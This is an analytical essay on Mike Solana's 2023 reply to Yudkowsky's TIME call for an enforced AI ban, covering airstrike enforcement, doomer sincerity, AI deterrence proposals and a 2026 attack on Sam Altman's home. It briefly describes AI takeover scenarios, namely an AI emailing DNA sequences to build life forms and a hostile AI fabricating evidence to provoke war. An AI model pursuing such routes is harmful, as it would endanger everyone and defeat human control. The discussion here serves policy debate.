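# Mike Solana's response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay and the calls to pause AI

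## The pause letter, the TIME essay and Mike Solana

In early April 2023, Mike Solana, a technology commentator and venture capital executive, published the essay *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* in his newsletter, Pirate Wires. It ridicules two proposals to halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence, both published the week before. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked AI laboratories to stop this work for six months. In a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide ban, which governments would enforce by bombing data centers if necessary.

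Both proposals would limit training runs, the computations that produce AI models. A training run often takes months and uses thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU cluster is a large group of these chips linked together in a data center. In *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, Jeremy Kahn (2023) explained in Fortune that capability had tended to increase with the size of a model and the number of chips needed to train it. Limiting training runs would therefore limit, at least roughly, how capable the next models will be.

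### The pause letter

The letter called on "all AI labs" to stop for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. The letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to a pause quickly.

The letter argued that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and that laboratories were racing to build digital minds that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones, build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace us, or risk losing control of our civilization. It said unelected tech leaders should not settle these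 questions alone. It also cited a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of computing power used for the most advanced ones. The letter said that point had arrived.

The letter proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking compliance. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, preferably on making existing models more accurate, easier to interpret and more trustworthy. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, settle who is liable for harm and find public money for safety research. The letter listed four precedents for a society holding back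 a technology: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous).

Much of this was vague, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published on 31 March, tried to clarify it. To define "more powerful than GPT-4", the institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power, so that a pause could apply above some threshold. It conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months. In the meantime, it hoped that companies racing each other would stop and coordinate. It believed they might even welcome this, since each felt pressure to go on as long as its rivals did. It also addressed the worry that other countries would catch up, saying that six months was too short for that.

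The institute is a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn helped found. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The letter is dated 22 March, but the institute kept it under embargo, and the press covered it on 29 March, after it had leaked on social media. By then more than 1,100 people had signed, and the count later passed 30,000. The best-known signatory was Elon Musk, who had also funded and advised the institute, according to *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023). Other signatories included Bengio, Russell, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, the researcher and entrepreneur Gary Marcus, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability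 AI.

Objections came the same day. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complained that the letter fed the hype about AI and drew attention away from harms already occurring. Andrew Ng, another pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium a terrible idea. Kahn reported that Ng told his Twitter followers there was no realistic way to carry it out without government enforcement. The letter contained little about enforcement beyond one sentence on governments stepping in, but Yudkowsky, writing on 29 March, discussed it in detail.

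### The TIME essay

TIME introduced Yudkowsky as a decision theorist who led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Aligning it means making it pursue the goals that its makers, or people generally, would want it to have. Yudkowsky is widely regarded as a founder of the alignment field. He is also the central figure of the rationalists, a community that grew up around his writing on reasoning and AI and is centered in the San Francisco Bay Area and on the website LessWrong.

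Yudkowsky had not signed the letter. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the people who had signed it, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He also thought its phrase about "human-competitive" intelligence missed the main issue, which is what happens once AI gets smarter than people. An AI much more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks is usually called a superintelligence. Nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds on the way to superintelligence lie, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

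Yudkowsky argued in the essay that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, because such systems consist of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers" and nobody knows how to make them care about human beings, or about sentient life at all. He thought this was possible in principle, but that it would take precision, preparation and new scientific insight, and probably a different kind of AI. In his view, an AI without that concern would not have to hate people to kill them. It would have its own goals, and could use the atoms people are made of for something else.

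He then argued that people would lose the resulting conflict completely. He compared it to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player, to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first, and to *Australopithecus* fighting *Homo sapiens*. He thought people would lose even though the AI would start inside a computer. Some laboratories already produce proteins to order from DNA sequences sent by email, and he thought an AI could use them to build artificial life forms, or go straight to manufacturing at the scale of molecules. The TIME essay describes no other concrete way for an AI to get out of the computer. The argument depends most on the step from an AI that does not care about people to one that destroys them all, but the essay gives that step only a few sentences and those comparisons. A reader who did not already find it plausible would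 have had to look for the longer argument elsewhere.

Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was too short. The field had taken more than sixty years to reach its present capabilities, and he thought that making superintelligence safe, in the sense of just not killing literally everyone, could easily take half as long. Researchers could not learn from a failure at the first critical attempt, as engineers normally do, because he believed everyone would be dead. He saw no plan that accounted for this, saying that OpenAI intended to have some future AI do the alignment work and that DeepMind, Google's laboratory, had no plan at all. He also said, without naming anyone, that many researchers in the industry expected a catastrophe but thought resigning would change nothing because others would carry on. This is a collective action problem, in which nobody gains by stopping alone, so he looked for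 a remedy from outside the industry.

Yudkowsky's remedy begins with an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If it starts in the United States, China has to be able to see that the Americans are not seeking an advantage. Yudkowsky considered one exemption, for AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology and never on internet text, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters.

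Besides a ban on new training runs, Yudkowsky wanted to shut down all large GPU clusters and all large runs. Smaller runs would be subject to a cap on the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and the cap would fall over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. To keep the work from moving to another country, governments would immediately make multinational agreements and track every GPU sold.

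The TIME essay argues that if intelligence reports show a country that refuses to join is building a GPU cluster, governments should be less afraid of a shooting conflict between nations than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the next paragraph, Yudkowsky writes that diplomacy should make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He adds, without specifying who would fire first, that it should also be explicit that allied nuclear powers would accept some risk of such an exchange if necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs.

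Much of the later quarrel is about the essay's wording. The airstrike clause is addressed to governments. It applies when a country outside the agreement is building a cluster, and the target is the data center. Yudkowsky proposed state force, meaning force that governments use to uphold a law or treaty, and he did not invite private persons to use violence anywhere in the essay.

### Solana and Pirate Wires

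Mike Solana works in marketing at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Peter Thiel cofounded and whose past investments include Airbnb and Stripe. The firm lists him as its chief marketing officer. He also runs its annual summit and Hereticon, which it bills as "a conference for thoughtcrime". When Peter Suderman (2022) wrote about him for the magazine Reason, in *Mike Solana Wants You to Commit Thought-Crimes*, Solana was a vice president who handled the firm's branding to attract young investors and companies. His profession gives him a stake in public enthusiasm for new technology, though that doesn't settle whether his arguments are good.

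Solana started Pirate Wires in 2020 as a newsletter, with money from Founders Fund and Thiel. It has since grown into a small media company with more than 100,000 subscribers and a following on the political right of Silicon Valley. Solana says it is fully independent. It covers technology, politics and culture in a combative style. In *About Us*, Solana complains of "draconian political censorship", promises to find the signal in the noise and signs off with "Subscribe, or die". Suderman called the newsletter irreverent and pointed, and described Solana as an outspoken critic of moralizing, pessimistic journalism about technology.

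Pirate Wires usually targets people it considers hostile to technology or growth, or too politically correct. Longreads' *Inside the Broletariat Revolution* (2024), an excerpt from reporting by Zoë Bernard, lists among them Anthony Fauci, the public health official; Katherine Maher, the head of the broadcaster NPR; diversity activists at Google; Disney; and above all the liberal politicians of San Francisco. Solana knew that Yudkowsky and his circle did not fit that list. They interested him because they were relatively pro-business and pro-technology, and knew the subject or were at least close to it. He called them doomers, a mostly mocking name for people who think advanced AI is likely to kill everyone.

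Solana's essay is undated, but it was probably published on Tuesday 4 April 2023, six days after the TIME essay. It is labelled "tuesday report #10" and mentions that Twitter had replaced its icon with Doge, the dog from an internet joke, on Monday. The essay is the lead item of a weekly digest and is followed by a long list of links to the week's news, from ByteDance's lobbying to a skiing lawsuit against Gwyneth Paltrow. Solana warned readers that it was "more of a piece" than his usual brief opener and told anyone tired of AI to skip ahead. Its heading, "Misaligned (human intelligence edition)", is a joke about alignment at the expense of the people who work on it.

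Solana's response is a newspaper-style column, written fast and for laughs, and it does not work through the technical case. He mocks the pause letter in passing and gives most of his attention to the airstrike proposal. He also argues from revealed preference, an economist's term for what people's conduct, rather than their words, suggests they want or believe. He grants that AI carries a great deal of risk. He quotes the airstrike clause and the nuclear sentence word for word. Yudkowsky had already posted clarifications of both on Twitter on 30 and 31 March, before Solana wrote the column. Solana regarded Yudkowsky's later statements there and on Lex Fridman's podcast as attempts to obscure what the essay had said, and he held Yudkowsky to the text in TIME.

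## Solana's objection to enforcing a ban with airstrikes

Solana objects to the airstrikes because Yudkowsky accepted some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs, and Solana sees no danger that could justify that risk. The only candidate he finds is the passage about an AI emailing DNA sequences to laboratories, which he dismisses as "magic, basically". He reasons that if this danger is speculation, then "the only non-speculative violence in this scenario" is the bombing that Yudkowsky proposed.

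Solana's objection is partly sound. Bombs and nuclear weapons exist and everyone knows what they do, whereas in 2023 nobody could show that an AI would kill everyone. But the strikes were speculative too, because they would happen only if governments first agreed on a ban and a country outside it then built a computing cluster, and Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

Solana also weakens his argument by agreeing with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently advanced AI would be too intelligent to predict. A ten-year-old can't say how the chess engine Stockfish will win, either. The lack of a convincing story about how an AI would kill people is therefore poor evidence that it couldn't, though it is no evidence that it would. Near the end of the essay, Solana says that real evidence of an impending apocalypse might move him to "okay, maybe bomb the nerds". So he does not reject airstrikes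 on principle, and he disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about how likely the catastrophe is.

### Solana's summary and the TIME text

Solana reduces Yudkowsky's proposal to three prescriptions. The first accurately describes Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium. The second is to shut down all the large GPU clusters, and Solana adds "whatever it takes here", a phrase Yudkowsky did not use. The third is to track GPU sales and "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters, including any nuclear power".

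The last item on the list changes Yudkowsky's proposal the most. Solana leaves out the international agreement and makes the country the target instead of its data center. Someone reading only the list would picture a government bombing others at will, but Yudkowsky had in mind a coalition enforcing a ban that also bound its own members. Solana also added the words "including any nuclear power", which match what Yudkowsky meant. In a note of 31 March, Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant the strike to go ahead even if the country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. Solana was also right that the threat covers countries that never signed the agreement.

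Solana is less accurate when he introduces the TIME essay as an argument that a greater risk of nuclear war is preferable to "the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot". The line is a joke, and it has a point, since the ban would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4's successors. But GPT-4 was already out, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it was about to kill anyone. Solana leaves out Yudkowsky's reason for accepting the risk of a nuclear exchange, which was to prevent extinction by some future superintelligence.

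Solana also says Yudkowsky predicts that everyone will die "imminently", which is a fairer description. Yudkowsky gave no date in TIME, but he wrote about a child who had just lost her first tooth and might not get to grow up. Solana recalls hearing him say in person that we would all be dead by 2027 or so.

VICE went further than Solana, who never accused Yudkowsky of calling for nuclear threats. VICE wrote in *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research.

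### State force and the word "violence"

Yudkowsky does not seem to have answered Solana's essay by name. One long commentary on LessWrong mentioned it, but only in a paragraph about whether doomers believe what they say. On 30 and 31 March, Yudkowsky answered on Twitter a charge that many people were making.

In the first note, Yudkowsky argued that law always rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, and if they try to escape, someone may shoot them. An effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He credited George Orwell and the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein with teaching him to admit this openly, and said he had been frank about these consequences so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty did not justify them. He used the word "violence" only for unlawful force. He thinks that laws restricting new housing are wrong, for example, and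 that the state ultimately enforces them with guns, but that someone who shot a city councilor over those laws could not fairly call the councilor violent.

In the second note, Yudkowsky denied having proposed nuclear strikes and said the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. Under his proposal, the allies would bomb the data center with conventional weapons and accept some risk of nuclear retaliation. He wanted them to announce this well in advance. Otherwise a country such as Russia might build a cluster in the mistaken belief that its nuclear threats would deter an attack. He blamed that kind of ambiguity for the start of both world wars.

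Solana's charge of obfuscation is hard to reconcile with the notes, in which Yudkowsky confirms the most alarming part of the proposal and retracts nothing that Solana quoted. Yudkowsky had also drawn the distinction between lawful force and violence weeks before the TIME essay. In February 2023, he explained that by "violence" he meant individuals initiating force, and added that he would in principle support military force to shut down laboratories working on superpathogens.

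The state-force reply is weaker when applied to a country that refused to sign the treaty, because that country never accepted the treaty's authority, whereas people who break a law live under the government that made it. Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories and that an alliance threatening a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". His one precedent was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, a commenter added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria and pointed out that neither attack had led to war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. Neither precedent covers a strike on a nuclear power, which is the hard case in Yudkowsky's proposal.

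People on LessWrong argued over whether "a call for violence" was a fair description. One participant worried that the public would hear "unilaterally bomb data centers" when Yudkowsky meant a treaty enforced like those on nuclear and biological weapons. A critic answered that countries rarely start wars over breaches of arms treaties, and that a call for preemptive war deserved much more scrutiny than a proposal for an ordinary federal law, even if force stands behind both. The LessWrong commentary that mentions Solana defined a call for violence, in common usage, as a call for unlawful violent acts, for launching a war, or for some other specific and imminent violent act. Yudkowsky had called on governments to be ready for war under stated conditions, not to launch one that spring. That is still a more serious request than the comparison with ordinary law enforcement suggests.

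Yudkowsky thought the intended meaning was obvious to readers unless others had misled them about the text. A LessWrong user who otherwise found his notes useful disagreed, because some of the site's readers seemed to have misunderstood it on their own.

A Russian reader who disliked the talk of bombing Russian data centers asked whether supporters would also bomb an American one if China and Russia joined the ban and the United States refused. Some said they would. One compared the case to the United States defying most of the world to develop a bioweapon that kills everyone it infects. This position is at least consistent, but it would require Americans to accept airstrikes on their own country if it refused the ban.

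### How much a strike would have to achieve

Solana complains that industry leaders and thoughtful people in technology did not criticize the calls for violence. As an example, he cites a post by someone he "generally" likes but does not name. But some people who worried about AI did criticize the proposal. One wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum arguing that nuclear threats would backfire.

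Solana granted that enforcing a ban with airstrikes might make sense for someone almost certain of doom, but he argued from the position of the majority, who were not. He put the chance that the United States would comply below 1% if Xi Jinping told it to dismantle OpenAI within six months or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. He thought Americans would suspect a bluff and expect one concession to invite further ultimatums. They would more likely speed up AI research, cut corners on safety and hide their data centers. China would then have to back down or start a war. He thought a treaty among many countries would not change this, because a nuclear power outside it would be in the same position as the United States in the example.

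The post also argues that a world that feared AI enough to risk nuclear war over it could first spend enormous sums on alignment research, or cut a defiant country off from chips and the internet. It argues that bombing a small country such as Uganda for trying to build a medical AI would be wrong when that country had never agreed to the ban, and that a hostile AI could exploit the policy by fabricating evidence of a hidden cluster and letting the great powers fight over it.

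Several of these objections concern what a strike would accomplish, which Solana doesn't address. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. If bombing a data center carried a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill 2 billion people, the expected loss would be 100 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point that the strike took off the chance of extinction would save 80 million lives in expectation. The strike would have to lower that chance by 1.25 points to offset the expected loss.

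| Chance of extinction without the strike | Chance with the strike | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost in nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 400 million | 100 million |
| 10% | 9% | 80 million | 100 million |
| 99% | 98.5% | 40 million | 100 million |
| 1% | 0% | 80 million | 100 million |

On these numbers, only the strike in the first row is worth it. Someone who is almost sure of doom, as in the third row, should still oppose a strike that barely reduces the risk, perhaps because other countries would go on building. If the Effective Altruism Forum writer is right that threats would speed up the race, the strike would kill people and also make deaths from AI more likely. In the last row, the strike removes all the risk, but the risk was too small to justify it.

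The last row resembles a remark in a LessWrong discussion of the TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. A commenter who put the risk at about 1% wrote that almost everyone would find Yudkowsky's proposals "deranged" at that level, but that at 50% or more "we all become Butlerian Jihadists", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Another objected that 1% of 8 billion people is still 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research. They can both be right, because safety research does not risk a nuclear war as airstrikes would.

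The calculation leaves out future generations and the chance that a credible threat would keep a country from building the cluster, both of which would favor the strike. It also leaves out the harm done by the ban itself. A commenter in the same discussion estimated that between 1.9 and 3.8 billion people would die of aging during a thirty-year ban, and argued that anyone who thinks only advanced AI can extend human life should count those deaths against the ban. Including these factors can reverse the result, so the arithmetic is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement. Another LessWrong critic accepted that one should do whatever achieves an overwhelmingly important end, but did not believe that bombing GPU clusters abroad would do much to achieve it.

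### Teller and Compton

Solana cites a precedent from 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, another physicist, thought that work on the bomb should stop if there was even a slight chance of this. The work went on, and "now we have nuclear power". Solana admits that this is only one anecdote in favor of staying calm, but says that people who expect an AI apocalypse have none. That second point is weak, because nobody could have an anecdote about human extinction.

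The physicists settled the matter by calculation. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the 1946 report in which Teller and two colleagues summarized the work. They asked whether nitrogen nuclei in very hot air would fuse and release enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction. It can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The main loss comes from electrons, which radiate energy, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent. Where the physicists lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger by making extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The physicists still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental foundation.

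The episode supports Solana in that it shows a brilliant scientist can imagine a doomsday that physics rules out, but otherwise it fits Yudkowsky's position better. The scientists took a remote chance of extinction seriously and checked it against known physics, using pessimistic assumptions. Nobody could do the same for superintelligence in 2023, and Yudkowsky complained in TIME that nobody could calculate where the dangerous thresholds lay. Compton, whom Solana calls quite rational, held a view much like Yudkowsky's, that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis", as Inside Science quotes it, than to risk ending mankind. The work that went ahead also produced the nuclear arsenals that make the airstrike clause so frightening.

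A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* used the same comparison to argue against a pause. The commenter held that whether a superintelligence could overcome its shortages of computing power, money, robots and data is already a fixed fact, as was whether air would burn. A pause would therefore either delay an unavoidable end or cause deaths for no benefit. But this argument depends on people learning nothing useful during the pause, and the bomb physicists had found their main answer before the first test in July 1945.

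### Strikes on data centers since 2023

Yudkowsky has not softened the proposal. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* making it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They want countries to be ready to bomb unregistered data centers even at the risk of nuclear war, because they argue that data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons.

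By then, people with much more standing in Washington had written about similar strikes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. It is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power attacks another because it expects to be destroyed in return. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project with anything from covert cyberattacks to "potential kinetic strikes on datacenters". They have reason to do so because the project would put them at the mercy of the winner if it succeeded and might release an AI that nobody controls if it failed.

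Hendrycks and colleagues say that this already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Much of their advice is meant to keep the standoff stable. They say states should agree on clear ladders of escalation, make their data centers more transparent to rivals and build them far from cities. But they also recommend "targeted disruption" of destabilizing projects. They point out that leaders also considered preventive attacks in the nuclear age. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program.

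The proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues only partly resembles the TIME essay. Yudkowsky wanted a ban that applied to everyone, and called anyone who talked of arms races a fool. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the competition to continue and advise states to become better at it. Their plan does not need a worldwide treaty, since each state would act to protect itself. Still, they treat an attack on a data center as a normal subject for strategists, which is some evidence against Solana's view that only a "raving lunatic" would raise it, though not evidence that such an attack would work.

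When LessWrong users discussed the paper, a participant who worked in Washington policy circles was puzzled that AI policy people avoided the subject, since national security officials had already said they might answer some cyberattacks with physical force. Among such officials, the participant wrote, the gaffe would be to call something a major threat and then rule out military action against it. Another user attributed the silence to 2023, when people in AI policy watched others mock Yudkowsky and assumed they would be mocked too. Some had told this user that Yudkowsky's mention of airstrikes was one of the worst things ever done for AI policy, and had cited the mocking Twitter threads as proof. These are the impressions of a few insiders, and they concern the ridicule in general, not Solana's essay.

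A third participant put more of the blame on the TIME essay, because Yudkowsky had described no escalation steps short of a strike and had not explained how governments would reach an agreement, track the chips or detect cheating. This participant had worried in 2023 that the essay would discredit all of AI safety, but thought the damage had faded because so many different people now worried about AI that one of them could no longer embarrass the rest.

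## Solana on the sincerity of AI doomers and the danger of violence

Solana tried to explain in two essays, written five years apart, why people expect AI to kill everyone. In the later one, the 2023 essay about the airstrikes, he also argued that most people who predict this don't believe it, and warned that their talk would get someone killed.

### Projection and status

*Rorschach* (Solana, 2018), later reissued in Pirate Wires, begins with the line "I don't fear artificial intelligence, I fear people who fear artificial intelligence." Its title refers to the inkblot test, in which patients describe a meaningless shape and supposedly reveal something about themselves. Solana thinks people do the same when they describe a superintelligence. He imagines a conscious machine that keeps making itself smarter, until the gap between it and the cleverest human is a thousand times the gap between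 a human and a dog. He argues that nobody can know what such a machine would want, so people imagine the only mind they know from the inside, their own, with more power. He concludes that anyone who then sees a monster is afraid of something "exactly like" themselves.

Projection could explain a good deal of science fiction. Solana points out that most fictional AIs look human, though there is no technical reason for this. The explanation works less well for Yudkowsky, whose AI would kill people because it has another use for their atoms, not because it hates them or wants to rule them. Few people would find that motive in themselves. Solana mentions a version in which the machine hardly notices humanity, but doesn't explain whose mind it would reflect. An optimist who expects a kindly superintelligence may also be describing himself. Solana's own definition of general AI, "a computer that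 wants stuff, and chiefly to live", already gives the machine an animal's instinct for survival.

Solana adds that many people who fear AI have not thought about it deeply and take their cues from their neighbors, or from a press that sells horror stories. In 2023 he made social influence his main explanation for the fear. He wrote that the belief had become "a tech industry intelligence signal" that spread from the rationalists, "a very niche subculture of Bay Area zealots". Because AI is about intelligence, he argued, fearing it in public is a safe way to show off special insight into intelligence. He allows that some of the worry is honest, but thinks that most of Yudkowsky's fans who say everyone will die mean roughly "I'm one of the smart ones who gets it".

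A wish to look clever would explain why people with little technical knowledge adopt the belief. It would also explain why, as Solana complains, respected people in technology hesitated to criticize the airstrike proposal, since they had a reputation for thoughtfulness to protect. But whether the belief makes someone look clever depends on the audience. One LessWrong user recalled that people in AI policy in Washington avoided the subject of airstrikes because they expected mockery.

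The belief also predates its prestige. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, replies to people who doubted that AI researchers could be serious about this. He points out that these researchers have thought and written about it since the mid-2000s, when it would have impressed few people in the technology industry. By September 2026 the fear was no longer niche either. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reported those warnings days after OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the current phase of AI scary and uncontrollable. Because the people running the largest AI companies now express this fear in public, holding it no longer marks anyone as one of the few who get it.

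Solana's two explanations do not fit together well. People who project their own dark side onto a machine are really afraid of it, but people who want to look clever need not be. His later argument that doomers are insincere therefore depends on the status explanation, and *Rorschach* does not support it.

Neither explanation bears directly on what a superintelligence would do. A student who mentions the age of the Earth to sound clever may still have it right. But a social explanation can weaken the believers' agreement as evidence. If the members of a community would predict doom whether or not the danger was real, their agreement is not evidence of the danger, and an outsider has to look at their arguments instead. Solana spends little of his essay on those arguments.

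Pirate Wires returned to the psychology of doomers in the second half of October 2026, with an article described in its subtitle as "an earnest philosophical inquiry". In the subtitle, Pirate Wires pairs the belief of "a small group of people in the bay area" that AI will soon kill everyone with lurid claims about the group's sex life, and asks what might explain this. Explaining both would not settle whether AI is dangerous. The description of the believers as a small local group was also out of date, coming a month after Anthropic's warnings.

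### The argument from revealed preference

Solana argues that doomers are insincere by comparing them with opponents of abortion. He thinks abortion is wrong but morally grey, and is pro-choice. He writes that he never really believed the people who call abortion murder, except for those who planted pipe bombs at clinics. If a factory down the block were killing newborn babies, he asks, why would the others not plant bombs too? Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

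1. Anyone who really believed that AI was about to kill everyone would use violence to stop it.
2. Almost no doomers use violence.
3. Therefore almost no doomers really believe it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and doomers are indeed overwhelmingly peaceful, so the argument depends on how reliably belief in AI doom would lead to violence.

How much a doomer's peaceful conduct reveals about his sincerity depends on how often sincere doomers turn violent, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 1,000 people say AI will kill everyone and 500 of them mean it. If 90% of the sincere ones turned violent, only 50 of the remaining 550 peaceful people would be sincere, or about 9%, and Solana would be right to doubt any peaceful doomer he met. If only 1% turned violent, 495 of the 995 peaceful people would be sincere, which is still almost half, so peaceful conduct would be almost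 no evidence of insincerity. Solana himself gives a reason to expect the lower figure when he writes that the average person is "incurably moderate", since moderate people rarely turn violent over any belief, including this one.

Many people have made the same argument since. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, collected examples in April 2026 in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. One person asked an activist why she didn't bomb a data center, and another wrote that doomers who believed their own warnings and stayed peaceful were cowards. Mowshowitz replies that violence is immoral and also doesn't work, because "nothing hurts your cause more". Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's coauthor, said, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Both deny that a sincere believer would turn to violence, and either of Mowshowitz's reasons would be enough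 to keep such a believer peaceful.

The moral reason is easier to dispute. Mowshowitz holds that violence would be wrong even if it worked, but he gives little argument for this, and many moral views permit force against someone about to kill billions. One reader objected in the comments on his post that states were founded on violence.

The practical reason holds even for a believer who cares only about results. Killing one executive would leave the other laboratories, their chips and the published research in place, and would probably turn the public against anyone who wanted a ban. If so, violence would make extinction more likely, and the people who believed most firmly in the danger would have the most reason to avoid violence. Yudkowsky titled his own reply to the 2026 attack *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

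Solana's test also gives odd results when applied to opponents of a ban. The LessWrong commenter who estimated that a thirty-year ban on AI would let billions of people die of aging did not propose attacking the ban's supporters, but nobody would conclude from this that the commenter was lying. Mowshowitz does, however, describe supporters of faster AI development who call anyone delaying it a murderer, because AI could cure diseases, and who have called for violence for that reason.

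Solana's better example is people who warn about global warming and buy waterfront property on Martha's Vineyard. Nobody has a moral duty to buy such a house, and buyers who expected the sea to take it would expect to lose their own money. The comparable cases for AI are doomers who pay for the products of the companies they fear, the subject of one of the taunts in Mowshowitz's collection, and Anthropic employees who warn of extinction and go on building AI. This conduct is harder to reconcile with the belief than a failure to plant bombs. But these people may still be sincere if they think the work would go on without them, an explanation Yudkowsky gave in TIME. Some do leave, including an Anthropic researcher who resigned before Goedecke wrote his piece and said that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out.

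The comparison with clinic bombers also shifts the argument from state force to lone attackers. Yudkowsky had asked governments to enforce a treaty, and he distinguished this from violence by individuals. Solana spends much of his essay on the airstrikes, then asks in effect why doomers don't attack "the engineers down the block". He doesn't expect Yudkowsky to do so, because Yudkowsky's behavior shows a preference for "podcasts generally". But someone who thinks only a worldwide ban can prevent extinction has to persuade governments and voters, and going on podcasts is a reasonable way to begin.

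Solana goes further and says that the doomers' insincerity alone casts doubt on most of what they prescribe. Insincerity would be a good reason to stop taking their word for the danger, which matters to readers who can't judge the technical case. But it would not show that the policy is wrong, because people can recommend a sound policy insincerely.

### "You're going to get someone killed"

Solana ends the essay with this warning to doomers. He has already indicated that the killing might be done by one of the world's many crazy people "looking for a reason to do really crazy shit". The warning doesn't strictly contradict his argument about sincerity, since doomers may not mean what they say even if a few of their listeners believe them. But the two arguments together leave doomers no acceptable way to behave, because Solana concludes from their peacefulness that they don't believe what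 they say, yet blames them for saying it if a listener turns violent.

The warning is also hard to reconcile with his claim that real belief leads to violence. The statement that AI will kill everyone contains no instruction to attack a person or a building. To get from that statement to violence, a listener has to assume that a true believer would choose violence. Solana makes this assumption, and Mowshowitz and Soares reject it. Solana meant his claim to discredit the doomers, but an unstable reader who already expected doom could take it as a reproach for doing nothing.

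A cofounder of Stop AI, a Bay Area protest group, had reasoned in roughly this way before the attack on Altman's home. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, he gave up the group's commitment to nonviolence and assaulted another member. He had said that almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to kill every living thing on Earth. The group worried that he might get a weapon, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

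### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on Friday 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, according to the criminal complaint, which Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* summarizes. He then allegedly drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. No one was hurt in the attack.

The accused, Moreno-Gama, had traveled from Texas to carry out the attack, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The following Monday the FBI raided his home there and found a document with the names and addresses of other AI executives, investors and board members. In it he allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". He had posted against AI on Substack and Instagram since the summer of 2024. He had also joined the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt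 to AI development, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", an allusion to *Dune* that a LessWrong commenter had also made when discussing the TIME essay.

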